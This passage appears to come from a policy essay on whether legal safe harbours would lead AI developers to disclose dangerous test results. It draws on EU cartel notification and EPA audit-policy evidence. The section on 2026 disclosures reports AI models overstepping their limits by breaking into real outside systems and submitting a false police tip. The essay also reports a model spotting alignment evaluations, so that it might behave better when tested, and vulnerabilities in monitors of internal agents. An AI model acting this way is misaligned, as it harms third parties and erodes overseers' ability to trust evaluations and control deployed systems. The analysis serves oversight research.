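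Finally, a tax dispute is about how to divide money between the taxpayer and the government. The victims of a biological attack could lose far more than the developer's $400 million, and their losses don't appear in its calculation. Customers injured by a company's products can discipline it by buying elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that markets discipline companies much less for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who never bought the product.

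### What outsiders infer from silence

A developer might still publish a bad result because silence would look worse. For example, five developers might run the same test and get risk scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score is worse. Outsiders know that every developer has a score. If nobody publishes, they assume each developer has the average score of 50, so the developers with 10 and 30 publish to show they are safer. The remaining three now average 70, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The last two average 80, so the one with 70 publishes as well. Only the developer with 90 is left, and everyone can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

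Disclosure stops early if outsiders don't know who has run the test. Suppose five more developers haven't tested, and outsiders assume that their models have an average risk of 50. If the developers with scores of 70 and 90 stay silent, outsiders would estimate an average risk of about 59 across the seven silent developers. Either of the two would look worse if it published its score, so both have reason to hide among the developers that have nothing to report.

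Large AI developers routinely test whether their models help with biological weapons, so a safety report that skipped the subject would attract attention. But outsiders have no reason to expect results from an unusual experiment that one researcher thought of, and a developer may well first discover a new danger through such an experiment. Unravelling also depends on readers caring about the score. Investors might, but a customer who wants help with programming may not mind that the same model is good at virology.

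### Agreements notified to the European Commission

For more than 40 years the European Union ran a system in which firms disclosed possibly illegal conduct in return for protection. Its law prohibited companies from making agreements that restricted competition, but exempted agreements that met certain conditions. Under a 1962 regulation, only the European Commission could grant an exemption, and companies had to notify it of most agreements to get one. Notifying also gave them immunity from fines, though the Commission could withdraw that immunity.

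Some people hoped that notifications would reveal harmful agreements. In 1961 the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that the paperwork might instead leave officials no time to examine agreements seriously. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) concluded that the committee was right. It found that companies almost never notified the most serious infringements. In over 35 years, the Commission had prohibited a notified agreement without a complaint only nine times.

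Alexander Schaub, who ran the Commission's competition department, said that most notified agreements posed no significant problem. He complained in *Modernization of EC Competition Law* (Schaub 1999) that they distracted his staff from grave infringements, particularly the ones that companies never notified. Between 1988 and 1998, the Commission opened only 13% of new cases on its own initiative. Some companies also notified agreements to hold up cases against them at home, which they could do because national courts and authorities couldn't grant exemptions.

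Officials probably learned more than the count of nine suggests. The Commission closed only about 6% of its cases with a formal decision, and companies may have changed some agreements after an informal objection. The Commission was also arguing for the system's abolition when it published these figures. Still, the formula would predict its conclusion. A secret price-fixing cartel had almost no chance of an exemption and could not make its agreement lawful without giving up the profit, so immunity from fines was worth little to its members.

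The Council of the European Union abolished notification from 2004 through *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). One reason it gave was that the system kept the Commission from concentrating on the most serious infringements.

The European Commission's notification system was useful in its early years, when the exemption conditions were unclear and the Commission needed cases to work them out. AI law is at a similar stage, so regulators might learn a lot from ordinary reports even if developers withheld their most dangerous findings. The Commission also wanted to keep advance notification for some joint production ventures, because separating the companies afterwards would be difficult. That argument applies even more strongly to a developer about to publish a model's weights. But the Commission wanted to make notification compulsory for these ventures rather than rely on companies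 to volunteer.

### Violations disclosed to the EPA

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded firms for reporting their own violations. It divides a fine into two parts: one takes back whatever the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not treating its waste water, and the other is a punishment. Under the EPA's audit policy, a firm can escape the entire punishment if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60, but it still has to give up the gain.

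By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the audit policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
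| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The fines for disclosed violations are the amounts proposed before any reduction. The $17,800 covers only cases that the EPA handled itself, and fines in the cases it took to court averaged over $500,000. In one of the largest disclosures, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and the rest concerned missing plans for diesel spills.

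The structure of the fines could explain much of this. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting the batteries, while the punishment it escaped came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting was worthwhile if GTE saw more than about a 2% chance that the EPA would find out. If a firm's gain makes up two-thirds of the fine, reporting pays only when the chance of discovery is above 67%. Pfaff and Sanchirico derive this rule, which is equivalent to the earlier formula with no value placed on certainty or protection. A firm that ignores its emissions usually saves much more than one that forgets to file a form. An AI developer with a dangerous flagship model is like the polluter, because a lighter penalty won't give back the revenue it loses by delaying the release.

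Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some firms may have reported trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones, but they had no data to test this. Another possible explanation is that missing forms are easier to find than leaks. The policy also excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so some of the worst cases could not have qualified. A broader offer might have drawn reports of more serious violations than the minor ones this policy attracted.

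Even a trivial disclosure might help a regulator judge which firms to trust. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had similar recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, and inspectors visited them 17% less often.

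Facilities with clean recent records accounted for these improvements. Their accidental releases fell by 23% after they disclosed, while facilities with recent violations showed no clear change. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, because they reduced visits only to the facilities with clean records. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), again found better environmental performance among disclosers, and also found better compliance.

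These results suggest that the EPA's leniency was mostly justified. But facilities reported their own accidental releases, so one that became less candid would have looked cleaner. The EPA could also use years of inspection records to check a discloser's past. AI regulators have no comparable record, so they would find it harder to tell whether a developer that reports small problems is careful or is trying to look careful.

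### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

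Anthropic volunteered this unflattering conclusion without a safe harbour. But the break-ins affected other organisations, which had their own logs and might have traced the intrusions. Discovery was therefore much more likely than for a test result that never leaves the company, so the formula would predict disclosure.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). If Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, better monitoring would have reduced the delay more than a stronger incentive to report.

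The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation began in the summer, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's disclosures prompted it. Other developers may conclude that disclosing an incident invites an investigation, and that hiding a bad result is riskier because the FTC can get their internal documents anyway. Both are reasons for a developer that hasn't yet run a test to avoid producing a record of its results.

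Anthropic also let an outside evaluator see internal data about how fast its models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more. The access was still valuable because it let METR say that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

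Developers know less about their models than this discussion has assumed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model would have behaved differently elsewhere. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a developer could honestly publish every result and still understate the danger. Promising developers protection won't get them to report dangers that their tests missed.

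Developers also use some of their most capable models inside the company, where outsiders are even less likely to notice a problem. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers must reveal about this use. They propose disclosing details such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, with a summary for the public and the sensitive parts for regulators. They admit that regulators may still dislike what they see, which is likely to be a developer's main worry about its worst findings.

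### Whether protection would bring findings out

Supporters of protection can argue that most worrying results are ambiguous at first. If the law protects the report, the developer's lawyers have less reason to discourage a larger experiment. The safety team can then tell the regulator early, get advice on a better test and perhaps learn that another developer has seen the same thing. The regulator can warn other developers before they release similar models. Even a few such reports could be very useful.

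Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that self-reporting saves a regulator the cost of finding those who come forward. It also spares those who report uncertainty, because they accept a known penalty instead of risking a larger one. However, the people in this model already know what they have done. An AI developer may have to run an expensive test before it has anything to report, so it also needs a reason to run the test.

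The opposing argument is that developers would choose which findings to protect. A developer could report dozens of small problems, earn a reputation for openness and get less scrutiny, while withholding the one result that threatens its main product. After a disaster, it could cite its many disclosures as proof of good faith. The reports would also take up officials' time. If an office had ten analysts who each worked 220 days a year, and developers sent it 500 reports that took two days each to read, the analysts would spend 1,000 of their 2,200 working days reading them.

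The European and American records support this second argument more than the first, at least for the most serious findings. Companies brought the European Commission agreements they expected it to approve, and told the EPA about violations they could admit with little harm to themselves. Protection alone would probably lead a developer to report dangers that it can fix or that somebody else is likely to discover. To learn about a danger that could stop a major release, a regulator would also need a good chance of finding it without the developer's help.

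### Designing protection for candour

One proposal is to protect a developer only for the facts it reports. If it discloses a result about biological weapons, the regulator can't punish it for having found that result, but can still act on a cyberattack result that it left out. This prevents one disclosure from excusing everything else. But it encourages developers to report everything, which may make a serious result hard to find in a long appendix. To avoid this, regulators could protect only the facts that appear in a short summary at the front of the report.

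The protection should also not extend to what the developer does after reporting. A developer that reports a danger and delays the release deserves protection for having reported it. But if it releases the model anyway, it should have to defend the release like any other company, with the report as evidence of what it knew.

A regulator could cancel the protection of a developer that leaves out something important, as the IRS does with rulings, but this threat is weak when the omission is unlikely to be discovered. If the protection is worth $200 million, a 5% chance of losing it adds only $10 million to the expected cost of an omission, while a 30% chance adds $60 million. Regulators may also be reluctant to carry out the threat. The European Commission could withdraw a notifying company's immunity from fines, but did so only in exceptional cases. And a developer that has already left something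 out would have a reason to keep hiding it, so the law should allow a short period for late corrections, perhaps modelled on the EPA's 21 days.

It is harder to decide what should expire when a model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. This makes sense for a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, but less sense for a developer's protection for reporting a bad result, because the developer would then risk punishment for that report every time it updated the model. The law could let the safety conclusion expire when the model changes but keep the protection for the report.

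Access for outside auditors is the most promising of these features because it can raise the chance of discovery, which affects the formula more than any realistic penalty does. Even brief access can be productive. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

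But auditors can't yet promise to find everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper also recommends protecting auditors and researchers who follow good practice, which could make discovery more likely without shielding the developer.

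Insurers could be another source of outside scrutiny. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the insurer to inspect the others closely. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

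Outsiders could draw conclusions from what a published summary left out if it listed the tests a developer ran as well as the results it chose to describe. A developer could disclose that it tested 40 people on tasks related to biological weapons, and whether it repeated the experiment, without explaining how to make such weapons. Regulators could ask for the list of planned tests before training ends, when nobody yet knows which results will be embarrassing. If a planned test were then missing from the final summary, readers would know to ask about it.
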